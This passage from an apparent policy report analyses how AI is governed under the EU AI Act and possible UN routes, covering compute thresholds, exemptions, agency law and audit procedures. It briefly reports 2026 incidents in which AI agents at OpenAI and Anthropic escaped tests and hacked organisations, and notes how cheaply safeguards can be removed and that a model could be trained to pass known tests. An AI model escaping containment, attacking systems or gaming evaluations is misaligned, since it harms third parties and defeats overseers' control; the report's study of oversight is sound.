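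National authorities will police most high-risk uses. As with chatbots, the AI Office takes over when the same company or group made both the system and its underlying model. It also takes over when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Even then, national authorities remain responsible for some sensitive fields, such as critical infrastructure and the courts.

Most of the high-risk list deals with harm to one person at a time, such as being unfairly refused a loan. People who want international inspections worry about harms such as large cyberattacks or loss of control over AI, which mostly come under the rules on general-purpose models. Only the Commission enforces those rules. Lawfare contrasts this with EU privacy law, where 27 national authorities share enforcement and some have drawn criticism for limited resources and inconsistent decisions.

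The Act has two tiers of general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model probably belongs to the lower tier if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document how it works and publish a summary of the training data. The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

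### Working out the systemic-risk threshold

Article 51 of the Act, which DATUREX (2024) reproduces, presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. Outsiders can estimate that total with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token during training. About two of these, one multiplication and one addition, go toward making a prediction, and about four go toward working out how the parameter should change.

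Suppose that two companies each train a model on 15 trillion tokens. One model has 70 billion parameters and the other has 400 billion:

- 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.
- 6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model would also cross it if its developer used about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, so a company that wanted to avoid the upper tier could stop at 23 trillion.

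Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and released it in January 2025, claiming that it rivalled the leading commercial models.

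A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider can argue that it exceptionally does not. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the upper tier, based on criteria such as its test results and number of users. But the Commission has to notice that model and make the case for including it, whereas a company whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model meets it or will do so. The best argument for counting operations is that a company knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, so it can give notice before there is a model to test.

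### Why a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, if a model took 10²⁵ operations to train when the Act entered into force in August 2024, an equally capable model would have needed about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, a ninth of the threshold.

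Hardware costs are also falling, by about 30 percent a year according to Stanford University's AI Index, which Gomes cites. At that rate, a training run of a fixed size would cost about half as much after two years, so more companies could afford to cross the threshold, including companies whose models are well behind the best.

Whether the threshold should fall or rise depends on its purpose. If regulators are worried about a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less computing power to produce. If they are worried about the unknown abilities of the newest models, it should rise with the size of those models, so that regulators do not spend their time on ordinary ones. The Act is closer to the second approach, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. That suits the AI Office,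 which is small, but a model that was dangerous in 2026 will not become safe just because better ones appear in 2028.

Some changes make a model more dangerous but barely affect the count of training operations. Models can now do better by working on a problem for longer when they answer, and that computing is not part of training. Removing safeguards also takes very little computing. For the 400-billion-parameter model, one pass over ten examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than a billionth of the original training. As Gomes points out, the Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification is significant. Removing the safeguards would normally fall far short of that, although other laws may cover what the person does with the modified model.

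Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The Commission can do so without a new law, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents member governments, can block the change within three months. A treaty would need a similarly quick procedure, because a threshold that every member had to renegotiate could be years out of date before it changed.

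### Military use and national security

Article 2 of the Act, reproduced in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. The main legal reason is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

The word "only" limits the exemption, so if an army lends a surveillance system to the police to investigate ordinary crime, the Act covers that use. The exemption covers AI systems but does not mention general-purpose models, so a company cannot escape the Commission's oversight by selling a model to an army as well as to the public. A model built for one army and never offered to anyone else would almost certainly stay outside the Act.

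The EU AI Act's military exemption leaves out some of the most dangerous AI that governments could build, and the UN's new bodies have the same gap. Without the exemption there would probably be no law, because few governments would let EU officials examine their weapons. But a drafter can base the exemption on what a system does rather than who owns it, as the Act does. If everything a defence ministry bought were exempt, a government could protect a favoured company by giving it a defence contract.

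### Research before release

The Act exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. A second exemption, which matters more for large companies, covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. It does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and companies must still obey other EU laws while they experiment.

For most products, it is sensible for the law to apply only once they reach the market. A university should not need a compliance department to try out an idea, and a faulty toaster cannot harm customers while it is still in the laboratory. But an AI agent with access to a computer network can do damage before anyone has bought it. Thieves can also steal an unreleased model, and its developer can use it internally. A law that applies only from market release may start too late for these risks.

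### The first EU case

The break-outs at OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026 are the first serious test of that exemption. On 31 July, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). A Reuters report carried by ARY News the next day, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), described cybersecurity talks between the Commission and the two companies. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

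Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

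Lawyers who doubt that the Act applies rely on the research exemption, since both break-outs happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports them, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On this reading, the Commission has no authority over a failed laboratory test, even if the test harms someone outside the laboratory.

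The other reading is that the companies failed to assess and reduce risks as the Act requires. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The word "development" would be odd if nothing before release counted. A company could reply that Article 55 applies only to models already on the market, and that "development" refers to flaws that arise in training and cause harm later.

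The exemption covers testing only before release, so the lawyers' reading looks stronger for a model that had never been on the EU market and much weaker for one that customers could already use. The Commission might have to treat the incidents separately, and could succeed on one and fail on another.

The exception for tests in real-world conditions probably does not help the Commission much, even for agents that attacked real organisations. The Act defines such tests as temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data about it. An agent that escapes by accident is not part of a planned trial.

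The duties on general-purpose models had applied for almost a year when OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. The companies may argue that it cannot punish them for what happened before then.

The Commission could avoid some of these arguments by investigating how the companies secure the models they already sell. The questions it asked in October about containment and monitoring would suit such a case. That case would be easier to defend in court, but it would address the break-outs less directly. The exemption does not excuse hacking, so national prosecutors could examine the incidents under computer-crime laws however the AI Act is interpreted.

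By early December 2026, the Commission was preparing formal investigations but had not opened any or found that either company had broken the law. If it goes ahead and a company challenges its decision, the Court of Justice will have to decide how far the research exemption extends.

A new proposal could settle this question in its text instead of leaving it to a court. It could keep the exemption for small research projects but apply the duties on the largest models from the start of training, rather than the start of sales. The change would affect only a few companies, and most of them could afford to comply. The companies would object that inspectors would see their most valuable secrets before the product had earned any money, so the proposal would also need strict confidentiality rules.

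## Finding the legal authority

The EU and the UN have only the powers that their member states have given them by treaty. If the Commission orders a company to withdraw a model and the company sues, the judges can ask which treaty article allowed the EU to pass the law that the order relies on. The EU has a suitable article for most of what it wants to do with AI, and no single government can block its use. The UN's nearest equivalent is the Security Council's power to deal with threats to peace, which any one of five governments can block.

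### The EU's internal-market article

The EU treaties contain no article on AI or on dangerous technology in general. The AI Act's main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets the EU replace differing national rules with common ones so that its internal market works. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) traces much of the draft's wording to a 2008 decision on product safety, so the EU regulates AI models much as it regulates products such as toys and lifts.

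A law under Article 114 needs a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Article 352, the fallback for aims that no other article covers, requires every government to agree. Even though no single government could veto it, the AI Act took more than five years to get from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to enforcement against makers of general-purpose models.

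The law must bring national rules closer together, and its purpose must be to help the internal market work, according to European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU?* (2014). The Court of Justice enforces these conditions, and in 2000 it annulled an EU ban on most tobacco advertising. Common rules on magazine adverts could help magazines circulate between countries, but banning adverts on café parasols and ashtrays did not help trade.

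An order to withdraw a dangerous model from sale fits Article 114 easily, because the market would split if France banned the model and Spain allowed it. Article 114 is harder to apply to a model that a company trains and uses only in its own laboratory. Supporters of EU duties that begin when training begins could argue that differing national rules on training would distort competition between developers. That argument is good when applied to companies that sell models, but weak when applied to a public institute that will never sell one.

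Common rules also limit what member states can do by themselves. Once the EU has harmonised a subject, a government that wants stricter rules usually has to justify them to the Commission. A weak EU law on AI models could therefore make it harder for France to pass a stronger one.

### Subsidiarity and national security

The principle of subsidiarity, in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), allows the EU to act only if member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. The EU can easily show this for the most capable models, because a few companies sell the same models in all 27 countries and a small state such as Malta is unlikely to build a laboratory to test each one. The case is harder to make for software that marks schoolwork. National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a proposed law, and if about a third of them do, the Commission must reconsider it.

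Governments have more influence when they negotiate the law itself. In January 2026, Italy, Germany and others were resisting the Commission's plan to give the AI Office more of the Act's enforcement, according to *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* (Bertuzzi, 2026). They wanted exceptions for sensitive areas and clearer limits on the Office's new powers. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that an earlier draft obliged the Office to open proceedings when it had a reasonable suspicion, while the compromise that came out of the talks only allowed it to investigate.

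National security is a firmer limit. Article 4(2) TEU makes it "the sole responsibility of each Member State", which is why the AI Act exempts military systems. But a government cannot exempt a private company from EU law just by invoking national security. In 2020 the Court ruled that EU privacy law applied when Britain made telecoms companies pass customers' data to its intelligence agencies. By the same reasoning, the Commission could probably keep supervising a publicly sold model after a defence ministry bought it, but it could not inspect how the ministry used it. To give the EU power over military AI, all 27 member states would have to agree on a treaty amendment and ratify it.

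### The Meroni doctrine and the short-selling case

Several groups want an independent agency to take over enforcement from the Commission, mainly because the Commission also negotiates with foreign governments. Zenner and Koomen (2026) write in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* that the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after the United States threatened tariffs. The main legal obstacle to creating such an agency comes from a dispute over scrap metal.

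In the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, ran a scheme to even out the price of scrap. Its executive left much of the work to two private-law bodies. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the levies it had to pay, and in 1958 the Court ruled in its favour. Under the resulting Meroni doctrine, an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks, but not discretion so wide that it amounts to making policy. A body with delegated powers could, for example, fine drivers according to a fixed scale but not decide how fast people may drive. Nor can an institution delegate powers that it does not have itself. In a 1981 case, Romano, the Court added that agencies could not make general rules.

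The Court loosened these limits in 2014, in a case about the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency that supervises parts of the financial markets. After the financial crisis, the EU gave ESMA the power to restrict or ban short selling, which means selling shares one does not own in the hope that the price will fall. Britain asked the Court to annul this power. The Court's adviser on the case agreed with Britain that the power went beyond what Article 114 allowed, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament* (2013).

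The judges disagreed and upheld the power. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) lists the conditions that persuaded them:

- ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or financial stability that had effects across borders.
- It could step in only if national authorities had done nothing or had not done enough.
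- It had to consider whether its measure would do disproportionate harm to the market.
- It had to consult the EU's board for systemic financial risk and notify national authorities.
- It had to review each measure at least every three months, so that none could be permanent.

The judges concluded that the power was "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review". They also accepted that a law under Article 114 can provide for decisions about a single product or company, as well as general rules. An AI agency would need this because it would mostly make decisions about individual models.

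*A Judicial Re-Thinking on the Delegation of Powers to European Agencies* (2019) concludes that the ruling made *Meroni* more flexible and superseded *Romano*. Zenner and Koomen are more cautious and think the line between carrying out a policy and exercising independent judgment still matters.

### What a separate AI agency could do

The EU could almost certainly give an AI agency the power to audit companies and fine them under criteria set in law. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) points out that ESMA can already investigate and fine some financial firms directly. So can the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which will directly supervise 40 financial groups.

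Whether the agency could also restrict models would depend on how the law described the power. A power to suspend a model for three months if it failed a set test, for example by giving a novice working instructions for a nerve agent, would resemble ESMA's. If the law instead let the agency withdraw any model whose risks outweighed its benefits, the agency would be deciding how much risk Europeans should accept, and a court might well annul the power. Bruegel says that the systemic risks in the AI Act are not yet well defined in practice. An agency that took over enforcement of the Act as it stands would therefore have to make many of these judgments itself.

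Other EU agencies offer two models for dividing the work. The European Medicines Agency assesses new drugs, but the Commission authorises them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency can act alone, and in March 2019 it suspended flights of Boeing's 737 MAX in Europe after two crashes. An AI agency could have a similar emergency power, while the Commission took permanent decisions on the agency's advice. This would be the safest design legally, although the Commission would still be open to foreign pressure.

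Moving the powers would not necessarily require treaty change. The treaties give the Commission its main powers over competition, but its powers over AI models come from the AI Act, which the EU can amend like any other law. In Zenner and Koomen's comparison of reform plans, an independent competition authority would require treaty change, but a digital agency that took over the rules on general-purpose models would "not necessarily" require it.

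They propose to turn the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which now mainly manages spending programmes, into an enforcement agency during the EU's 2028–2034 budget period. They expect this to be faster and cheaper than founding a new agency. But the general law on executive agencies excludes tasks that require discretion in "translating political choices into action", so the EU would probably have to give the converted agency a new legal basis.

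Bruegel recommends an independent agency to enforce the EU's law on online platforms, but finds that one may not suit the AI Act at present. Under the *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office*, the AI Office is currently part of a Commission department and follows the Commission's internal procedures. Its decisions are legally the Commission's own, so Meroni does not limit it as it would a separate agency. A new agency would also take years to set up. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which the Commission proposed in 2021, will not begin direct supervision until 2028.

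### What the UN Charter allows

The UN has no equivalent of Article 114. A government that wants UN rules on AI can ask the General Assembly for a recommendation, ask the Security Council for an order, or negotiate a new treaty.

| Route | UN Charter articles | Votes needed | Veto | Realistic time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | 10 to 14 (recommendations), 17 (budget), 22 (new bodies) | Two-thirds of those voting on important questions such as peace and security, otherwise a simple majority (Article 18) | None | Up to a year |
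| Security Council decision | 39 (finding a threat), 41 (measures without force), 42 (force), 25 (duty to comply) | Nine of 15 (Article 27) | China, France, Russia, the UK and the US | Weeks or months if all five accept it, otherwise never |
| New treaty | None needed, though members must register it with the UN (Article 102) | Usually two-thirds at the conference, then ratification by each state | None, but any state can stay out | About four years at best |

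The General Assembly is the easiest to use. Its scientific panel on AI published a first report only ten months after the resolution that created the panel. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*, an opinion essay from July 2026, suggests using the UN's existing facilities to build a small unit that evaluates models. The unit would invite AI companies to extend their voluntary testing agreements with the British and American institutes to include it. The essay argues that companies would want the credential of a UN evaluation because it would help them win trust beyond Washington and London.

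Such a unit could start without a treaty, but a company could refuse to take part or withdraw a model halfway through a test, and the General Assembly could not compel it to cooperate. To give the Assembly that power, two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, would have to ratify an amendment to the Charter.

### The Security Council and Resolution 1540

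The UN Charter normally keeps the UN out of a country's domestic affairs, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The Security Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Member states then have to carry out the measures it orders, even if these conflict with another treaty.

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has interpreted the term broadly. In 2014 it applied the term to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. A stolen AI model that criminals were using to shut down power grids would surely qualify if the Council's members wanted it to. Winning the vote would be harder, because a permanent member can veto Chapter VII measures, even those aimed at itself. The United States and China could therefore each protect their own companies.

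Most Chapter VII decisions concern one war, country or armed group, but the Council has also made rules for the whole world. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Council to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A few months later, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted to passing nuclear technology to other countries. On 28 April 2004 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which has no end date. It requires every state to have and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, to secure the related materials, and to control their export.

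Resolution 1540 may already cover some AI. Its definition of "related materials" includes technology on a country's own control list that could be used to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a government listed a model that can design a pathogen, the resolution would arguably require that government to control it. The Security Council would not need to vote again, but each government would decide for itself what to list.

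A new resolution could do the same for AI more directly. The Council could require every state to license the largest training runs, make developers protect their models against theft, and report serious incidents. States that never signed an AI treaty would still have to comply. Some governments would object on principle, as India and Pakistan did in 2004, when they questioned whether the Council should legislate for the world.

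The permanent members agreed on Resolution 1540 largely because it dealt with private groups and did not limit the members' own arsenals. A resolution to keep dangerous models away from criminals might pass for the same reason, but one that limited what American or Chinese companies could build almost certainly would not.

Even then, governments would have to handle enforcement. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 reviews states' reports and helps match those that need assistance with those that offer it. It does not inspect laboratories or punish anyone. The Council can order inspections, as it did in Iraq, but it would have to write that power into any resolution on AI.

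### How long a treaty takes

A treaty can create inspectors with powers that the UN does not have, but it binds only the states that ratify it. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which took less than four years to set up:

- **December 1953:** President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency in a speech to the General Assembly.
- **December 1954:** The Assembly endorsed the idea.
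- **Early 1956:** Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, negotiated a draft in Washington.
- **October 1956:** A conference of 81 countries approved the agency's founding treaty, its Statute.
- **July 1957:** The Statute took effect. It needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from Britain, Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States.

If an AI agency took as long to set up after Guterres's call in November 2026, it would exist by July 2030. PassBlue presents this history as encouraging because in 1953 two rival powers also dominated the technology and an agreement looked impossible. It says each came to prefer being able to see what the other was doing. But the Statute did not open American or Soviet weapons sites to inspectors, and the agency's inspections remained limited until the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required most countries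 to accept them. An AI treaty that let inspectors into the leading American and Chinese laboratories would require far more of both countries than the Statute did.

A treaty's conditions for taking effect can also give countries a veto in practice. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force because some of them have not ratified it. If an AI treaty requires American and Chinese ratification, either country can stop it, but without that requirement it may take effect without the countries where companies train most of the largest models.

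The United States would be hard to bring in even under a sympathetic president, because a formal treaty needs support from two-thirds of the senators voting. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, notes that American policy has been moving towards non-binding agreements. It also warns that people who model their proposals on decades-old organisations often underestimate how much world politics has changed since those organisations were founded.

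A framework convention would be one way to start sooner. China proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) argues for founding it on such a convention. The article describes how the International Civil Aviation Organization got nearly every country to adopt its standards without using sanctions. Countries that depart from a standard must notify the organisation, which makes their exceptions visible to the others. Governments also have a strong reason to follow the standards because airlines need permission to land abroad. A company can offer an AI model abroad over the internet, so the same method would probably work less well for AI unless countries also controlled access to their markets.

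### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe (2024) opened a binding AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe can also join the treaty.

By late October 2026, Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China or Russia. Only the EU had ratified, a step the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. It takes effect three to four months after meeting that threshold.

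Even once in force, the convention would create no international power to audit or restrict AI. Each country would have to make public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have to address the risks from private companies, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, while Ukraine chose to take other measures. The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act, so ratifying the convention gives the Commission no new powers over companies.

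Each country must also assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but it makes that decision itself. The convention does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The convention's research exemption is narrower than the AI Act's in one way, because it excludes tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whether or not they are planned trials in real-world conditions. A drafter could adapt that wording to cover agents that escape from a laboratory.

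If a government did nothing about a dangerous system, the other member countries could not send inspectors or impose a penalty under the convention. The government would have to report on its own measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. A conference of the member countries could discuss the problem and make recommendations. If a dispute followed, the countries would have to settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A government that disliked the pressure could leave the convention with about three months' notice.

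Each country must also set up an independent oversight body with the powers and resources it needs. This is the convention's most practical duty, because a national regulator could cite it when asking for more staff or a right to see company documents. The convention also allows further agreements on specific issues, so governments could in principle add one on inspections. Amending the convention itself to include inspections would be difficult, because every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect.

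## Auditing a company: the EU procedure

Unlike any UN body, the European Commission can require a company to give the Commission's testers access to an AI model. The AI Act creates this power in a few short articles, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out most of the practical details.

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a model on sale in Europe could help amateurs break into hospital networks. Its staff would normally talk to the company first, then send written questions, and demand the model itself only if the answers left doubts. They could do all of this before the Commission opened formal proceedings. The Office has made little or no use of the later steps so far, even with OpenAI and Anthropic.

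### Starting with a conversation

The AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with model providers since August 2025, a year before its enforcement powers began. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice". The Commission expects them to continue, and perhaps intensify, now that it can use its formal powers.

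A conversation is quick, and engineers may explain things that a company's lawyers would not put in writing. But the company chooses what to show. The Act's penalty for misleading answers applies to formal requests, so the Commission probably could not fine a company for being evasive in a meeting.

Companies that cooperate also get fewer formal questions. When the Commission sent its first requests in August 2026, it left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. According to Lawfare, the Commission has also promised to place more trust in companies that sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, and to send other companies more requests with more detailed questions. Meta is the best-known company that has not signed.

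An informal stage makes sense for an office with few staff, but it needs a time limit because a company could keep talking just to put off a formal request. If the AI Office still had no clear answer about the hospital attacks after, say, four weeks, it should put its questions in writing.

### Asking for documents

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, covers these written requests. The Commission can ask for the technical documents that providers must already keep and anything else it needs to judge whether they obey the Act. It must state its legal basis and purpose, list what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. Lawyers may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

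The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who wrote it and represents AI providers as a lawyer, says the Office had been very cooperative until then. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the security questions were mainly about how companies stop people, or AI, from stealing their models. The Commission also asked what companies do with safety advice from outsiders. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

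The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In several other areas of EU law, a company may decline a simple request as long as it doesn't mislead, and can be fined for not answering only after a binding decision. Article 91 doesn't make this distinction, and the Act would allow a fine for ignoring any request. According to Euractiv, however, the Commission's practice is to send a second request before it fines anyone. This probably adds a few weeks, but it would make a fine easier to defend in court.

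Companies can ask for more time if they give reasons before the deadline, and the Commission must consider whether a delay would harm the investigation. The Commission can treat a file as never received if it cannot open the file or the file contains malware. It can also arrange a live data feed from the company, which would help it track misuse over several weeks.

Older models can be exempt from most of this for now. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, notes that models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

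In the hospital case, the AI Office would ask for the company's own tests of hacking ability and its records of misuse. These would show what the company had looked for. If the company had never tested the model against hospital equipment, the documents would contain nothing about it, even if the company had been honest.

### The scientific panel and the AI Board

A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can also warn it about a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's upper tier. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. According to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a majority of all the members must support it, so a full panel needs 31 votes. The panel can also ask the Commission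 to request information from a company on the panel's behalf.

The Commission can act without an alert and doesn't have to act on one. An alert would still help it in court, because a judge would probably give weight to the opinion of 31 independent experts. But requiring that many experts to agree is slow, because one who discovered a danger would have to persuade 30 colleagues before the panel could formally warn anyone. Letting a group of five or six send an urgent alert would be faster but would produce more false alarms.

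Before testing a model, the AI Office has to consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Board can object but has no veto. Consulting it means telling 27 governments that an audit is coming, some of which want to protect their own AI companies, as France does with Mistral. Article 92, which governs the tests, sets no deadline for the Board's reply. Drafters who copy this step should add one, perhaps 48 hours in urgent cases.

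The reason for the audit also affects its speed. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows tests of whether a company obeys the Act only if the company's answers to written questions were insufficient. It allows tests to investigate systemic risk without this condition. If hospitals were already under attack, the AI Office could cite systemic risk as its reason for testing and skip the written questions.

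### Demanding access to the model

The Commission demands access by a formal decision, which must give reasons, set a deadline and specify the technical means. The Act itself mentions only application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use another, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation goes into much more detail. The Commission can ask for:

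- API access: testers send questions and read the answers, as a customer's software would. This is easy to arrange and reveals few secrets, but testers can't see how the model reached its answer.
- Source code: testers read the programs that train and run the model. They might find, for example, that a safety filter checks requests in English but not in Polish.
- Weights, the numbers a model has learned: testers can retrain a copy to see how easily its safeguards come off, or study what happens inside it as it answers. A thief who copied the weights would have the whole model.
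- Hosting infrastructure: testers examine the computers that run the model, including who can reach the weights and whether an agent could get onto the internet.
- The system's internal state: testers look at what is happening inside the system during a conversation, and change it.
- Employee-level access: testers can use whatever the company's own staff can use, which may include tools that customers never see.

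The company must not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the tests, and the Commission can set a minimum speed. Speed matters because good tests involve many questions. At one answer a minute, 3,000 questions would take 50 hours, but at one a second they would take 50 minutes.

The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record the tests, because a company that could see the questions might train its model to pass those specific tests. But logs also help to catch intruders, and turning them off while outsiders handle the weights creates a security risk. The testers should therefore keep their own record, which the company cannot access until the audit ends.

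The regulation allows testers to work on the company's machines or on a copy of the weights held by the Commission. Using the company's machines avoids creating a second copy that could be stolen, but the company may find ways to watch the tests. If the Commission takes a copy, it has to guard one of the most valuable files in the world. For most audits, it seems better to leave the weights where they are and turn logging off.

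A company would have a fairly weak case for arguing that access to weights goes further than the Act. An implementing regulation can spell out a law but not extend it, but the Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed the detailed list partly because it makes long court disputes over access less likely. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

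Uuk also wanted the regulation to guarantee access to a version of the model without its safeguards. Testers could then find out what the model could do if someone removed the safeguards, as well as what an ordinary user could get from the normal version. The final regulation does not mention versions without safeguards. The Commission could probably still obtain one through employee-level access if the company's staff use one.

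On the companies' side, CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) drew attention to the broad access powers and the strict rules on how companies may defend themselves. The draft regulation gave a company as little as 14 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and limited the answer to 50 pages. The final version raised the minimum to 21 days but kept the page limit.

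### Choosing who does the testing

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint outside experts. It can pick members of the scientific panel directly, choose from a standing list of people who answered a public call, or hire a firm through public procurement.

| Testers | Speed | Secrecy | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office staff | Can start at once if anyone is free | Best, since no outsiders are involved | Good knowledge of the law, but few people for any one specialism |
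| Scientific panel members | Quick, as no selection procedure is needed | Fairly good, though other panel members may hear of it | Strong researchers who may lack time for weeks of testing |
| Experts on a standing list | Quick once the list exists | Depends on each expert's own security | Widest choice of specialists |
| A firm hired through procurement | Slowest, possibly months | Weakest, because bidders learn about the work | A complete team with its own equipment |

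For the hospital case, the best team would probably be two or three AI Office staff and a few hacking specialists from a standing list. The EU also has a cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September 2026, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The companies presumably agreed to the tests, since the Commission had not formally demanded access to their models.

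Outside experts must keep what they learn secret, maintain proper security and declare their interests. The Commission examines whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, and looks at any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. It must take these ties into account, but they do not automatically disqualify an expert. The company can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss one who loses their independence or fails to protect secrets.

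Uuk thought the draft's independence rules were too weak. The rules covered mainly formal contracts, so they could miss research grants, free computing power and seats on advisory boards. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked in the drug industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority makes its experts declare interests going back five years. Both agencies publish the declarations.

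Copying those rules at once would leave the Commission with very few testers, because many of the people who know how to test the largest models have worked for or with the companies that build them. Uuk proposed letting people come straight from industry until August 2028 and then excluding anyone with a conflict of interest in the previous year. Experts would also have to wait a year after an audit before taking a job with a provider. Unlike the draft, the final regulation requires experts to declare their interests, but it does not include the waiting period, so an expert could finish an audit in May and join the company in June. This is a serious gap, because someone hoping for a well-paid job at an AI company has a reason to audit it leniently.

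The Commission doesn't have to publish the results either. Uuk recommended publishing a summary with trade secrets removed. Some secrecy is necessary, because a full report on how a model helps people attack hospitals would be a guide for attackers. But if the Commission publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

### What testing can miss

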